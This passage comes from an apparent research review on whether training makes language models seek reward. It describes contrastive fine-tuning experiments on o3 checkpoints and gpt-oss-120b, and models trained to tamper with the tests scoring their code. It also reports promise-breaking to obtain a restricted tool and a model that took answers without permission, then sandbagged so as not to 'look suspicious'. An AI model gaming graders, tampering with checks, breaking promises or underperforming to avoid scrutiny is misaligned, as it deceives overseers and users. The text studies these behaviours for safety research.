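To test whether the gap identifies the right party, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please the leadership. When asked directly whom they served, the copies named the intended party 99%, 82% and 94% of the time, respectively.

On a set of short Python problems, each copy's choices favoured the party it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing copy, for instance, used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when the preferences were reversed. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing copy still leaned slightly towards the grader. The unmodified model already leaned that way, and the user-pleasing copy had learned its aim least thoroughly. Training did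 move it towards users on all four sets. This suggests that the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at showing whom the model ultimately serves.

Random variation between fine-tuning runs seems small. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. But the runs shared most of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger.

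### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, the reinforcement learning that taught it to solve hard problems, before OpenAI gave it any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks, ten of which made the code part of a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report. The researchers scored only the style of the code.

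On average, the gap between the grader and each other party grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, with an estimated probability above 99.9% in each case. The gaps among the other parties changed much less. The estimated probability of growth was 62% for users against the leadership and 84% for the leadership against EU law, though it was 98% for users against EU law. So the model didn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

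The gap clearly grew on the short Python problems, but on longer programming exercises the probability that it grew was only 60% to 81%, depending on which party the grader was compared with. On coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model needs a restricted tool to finish its task, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

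| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. The later figure is about 6 bits, since 2⁶ is 64, but it measures how much the belief changes behaviour, not the goal's description length.

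The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't make it more dishonest. The opposite belief made it mostly honest. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break the promise much less often than it had before. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of who the documents said wanted honesty. On another task, which tempts the model to falsify a log, changing the belief also affected the late checkpoint much more than the early one.

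The widening gap could have causes other than reward-seeking, such as later checkpoints mentioning the documents more often in their reasoning. Among the longest fifth of transcripts on the ten moral-conflict tasks, the share mentioning the documents rose from about 1% to 11%. The gap still grew when the researchers kept only transcripts in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. But this is a weak check, because the filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's transcripts on any of those ten tasks.

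The models also mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's. One would expect this of a reward-seeker, but graders may simply come to mind more easily than company executives when a model is writing code. The researchers suggest testing the grader's preferences against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to coding, but they haven't run that test.

### Models that learned to bypass their tests

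For a further check, Redwood Research supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b and a version of the open-weight Kimi K2.5, both of which had learned through reinforcement learning to tamper with the tests that scored their code. The table shows how many points more often each model used comprehensions when the grader preferred them.

| Model | Average over the three other parties, before → after | Against users only, before → after |
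|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 → 86 | 29 → 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 → 15 | 0 → 7 |

These numbers are for one style on the short Python problems. The other styles showed the same trend on those problems, as did most of the other tasks, although Kimi was an exception on the promise-keeping task.

The gpt-oss result is probably the study's best evidence that the model learned more than a narrow habit. Tampering with tests has nothing to do with how a program builds a list, and the documents never mentioned the exploits. If the model had learned only "when a test fails, tamper with it", its preference for comprehensions should have stayed about as sensitive to the documents as before. Training seems to have taught it something closer to "find out what scores well and do that".

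However, the gpt-oss model that had learned to cheat may side with the grader partly because it forgets what the others want. When asked directly about the documents, it recalled the grader's preference 98% of the time but the leadership's only 67% of the time. Højmark and colleagues think the forgetting itself results from the model's aims. In one setting where it recalled users' preferences 71% of the time, training it on the users' documents alone raised recall to 99%, so it could learn them when nothing competed. This makes their explanation reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if the model recalled both sides equally well.

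The contrast between the two models also has more than one possible explanation. Redwood Research had already judged that the gpt-oss model internalized its training more than Kimi did, which is consistent with the measurement. But the contrast may instead arise because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, and Kimi comes from another company.

### What the study leaves open

Højmark and colleagues list several limits. The evidence for growth comes from one training run of one model family, and most of the tasks are short. They compared the grader with only a few parties, and something they didn't include, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, might influence the models more. They also had to adjust the documents repeatedly before the method worked, so a null result on a new model could mean either that it isn't a reward-seeker or that the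 documents were poor.

Fine-tuning on documents might also have unintended effects on a model, and the researchers didn't compare the models broadly before and after it. Future models may recognise planted beliefs. The researchers searched about 80,000 transcripts for signs of this and found one model that briefly suggested the planted information might be a distraction. The search could find only doubts that the models wrote down.

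The study's biggest limitation for the simplicity argument is that it can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, since either might break the promise if it believed the grader rewarded doing so.

### Spoken and unspoken reasoning about graders

Transcripts show a similar rise. In a post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya trace an earlier result by Schoen and colleagues (2025) back through o3's capabilities training. On alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming as a whole rose on both kinds of test. They also report an increase in more recent training runs.

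Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" also became more common and increasingly referred to whatever was scoring or monitoring the model. A search for only the word "grader" would have missed much of this. The model's explicit theories about what the environment rewarded became more varied too, which suggests that it was working out afresh what the grader would reward rather than just applying a fixed rule.

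Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no misaligned persona in these transcripts, and as far as they could observe, successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments. If the model was seldom rewarded for cheating, exploits alone may not explain its growing interest in graders. They could still explain some of it, since a check for obvious cheating wouldn't catch a grader that slightly overvalues a confident tone.

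Safety training then changed the reasoning in some tests much more than in others:

| Test | Metagaming, end of capabilities training → released o3 | Misaligned actions, end of capabilities training → released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
| A log that the model is tempted to falsify | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| A quiz where a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

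The fall in the log test might mean that the model now behaves honestly for honest reasons, or that it has stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are working on ways to tell the two apart. In a simpler test described in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the released o3 also scored lower than two checkpoints from its capabilities training. A comment there quotes the OpenAI researchers as saying they saw reasoning about reward increase again when capabilities training followed safety training, though they hadn't studied this in depth.

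Evidence about other companies' models comes mostly from the system cards they publish with a release, several of which Højmark and colleagues summarise. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, early snapshots of the model speculated about what a grader would probably check and shaped their answers to match. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training, and the model's internal distinction between environments that are easy and hard to cheat in grew stronger.

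Another incident, from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, fits a simple reward-maximizer less well. The model accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that wanted only the highest score would have no reason to hold back unless it expected suspicion to reduce its reward. The behaviour looks more like concern about a judge's opinion, or about getting caught.

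A model's behaviour is harder to interpret when the model gives no reason for it. METR, an evaluation organisation, detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. This shows that the model exploits graders, but a collection of habits could produce that behaviour without a goal of maximising reward. The o3 checkpoints looked for grading files in about a quarter to a third of attempts on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. The researchers note that searching alone doesn't show an intention to cheat, since a programmer might open a test file just to learn what the code should do.

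### One goal or many habits

The simplicity argument predicts the growth over o3's training if training gradually settles on "get high reward" as a short goal that covers every task. But the same growth would be expected if guessing what the checker will reward were a useful skill that carried over between tasks, as in the toy model of training across many environments. It could also come from graders that sometimes reward departures from what users want. Redwood Research's models show that this last cause can be powerful when the graders' flaws are easy to exploit, although o3's own training seems to have involved little open cheating. None of these studies measured or varied the length of a goal, so they can't show that shortness is the cause.

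Local habits explain the differences between situations more easily than a general pursuit of reward does. According to one comment on the forum version of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, only one of roughly 100 variants of an environment drew extensive reasoning about grading. In the contrastive study, the grader's influence grew on some coding tasks and not clearly on others. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that a model that pursued reward everywhere would put huge amounts of effort into strategies that had worked in training but are obviously useless outside it, and people who use these models don't usually see that.

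This evidence isn't decisive, because a single goal can produce patchy behaviour. A model with a global goal might reason about its grader only where there is something to gain, and might recall planted documents in some settings but not others. The researchers found that their models drew on the documents less on some tasks, which would hide any reward-seeking there.

Overall, the models appear to have a fairly general routine of working out what the checker favors and supplying it. The routine can extend to unfamiliar preferences, such as one for quotation marks, but only certain kinds of task trigger it. A description of such a model would have to be longer than "maximize reward", though probably much shorter than a list of separate habits for every kind of task.

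### An experiment that varies one cause at a time

Researchers could separate these explanations by training copies of one open-weight assistant on the same tasks for the same number of episodes, changing only one other condition.

| Training condition | What the grader does | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Scores only what the request asks for | The model before training | Growth when reward-seeking earns nothing extra |
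| B | Like A, but in 2% of episodes gives more for something the user didn't want | A | The effect of rewarding departures from intent |
| C | Like A, but also scores details that the user doesn't care about, with clues to them in the task files | A | The effect of making it useful to predict the grader |
| D | Like C, but with 16 kinds of grader instead of one | C | The effect of variety |

In condition C, for example, a user might not mind how a program writes dates, but the grader accepts only one format, and a file in the project shows which one. A model that works out which format the grader accepts will get more reward without acting against the user.

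The researchers would measure the contrastive gap between grader and users before and after training, with the gap between users and leadership as a control. They would use styles that no grader had scored during the reinforcement learning. With three styles and both directions, each measurement takes 12 fine-tuned copies. Five training runs per condition would give 20 trained models, so the experiment would need 252 copies, including 12 for the starting model. Repeating the training would help show how much the result depends on chance, which o3's single run can't show.

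If the gap grows as much in A as in the other conditions, neither faulty graders nor the usefulness of predicting them can be the main cause. Growth in B alone would point to faulty graders, and growth in C would mean that prediction can teach a model to follow its grader even when it never has to act against the user. To test for local habits, the researchers should also include a kind of task and grader that no copy saw in training. A single general goal should produce a gap on these unfamiliar tasks too, especially after D, while local habits should produce one only on familiar tasks. The researchers should also check that the models recall the documents equally well on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, since otherwise a missing gap could be due to poor recall.

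None of these conditions changes the length of a goal. To change it, researchers could invent two offices that both review the model's work, then train the model on documents about them before reinforcement learning starts. Nine-tenths of the documents would describe one office, which should make "please this office" the easier goal to install. The researchers could test this on separate copies of the model by checking whether that goal takes fewer TinyLoRA parameters. They would then fine-tune the model briefly until it mentioned both offices equally often, and swap the offices' names in half of the runs.

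During reinforcement learning, the two offices would always prefer the same answer, so pleasing either would earn the same reward on every task. New documents would then give them opposite preferences. If the model sided with the office that was easier to install as a goal, and did so more strongly than before reinforcement learning, training would have favoured the shorter goal without any difference in reward or coverage to explain it.

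The equalising step might fail, because making the model think of both offices equally often could also make them equally easy to install. Researchers then couldn't vary a goal's length separately from how readily the model thinks of it, and it would be hard to tell whether training favours short goals or strengthens whatever the model already tends to think about.
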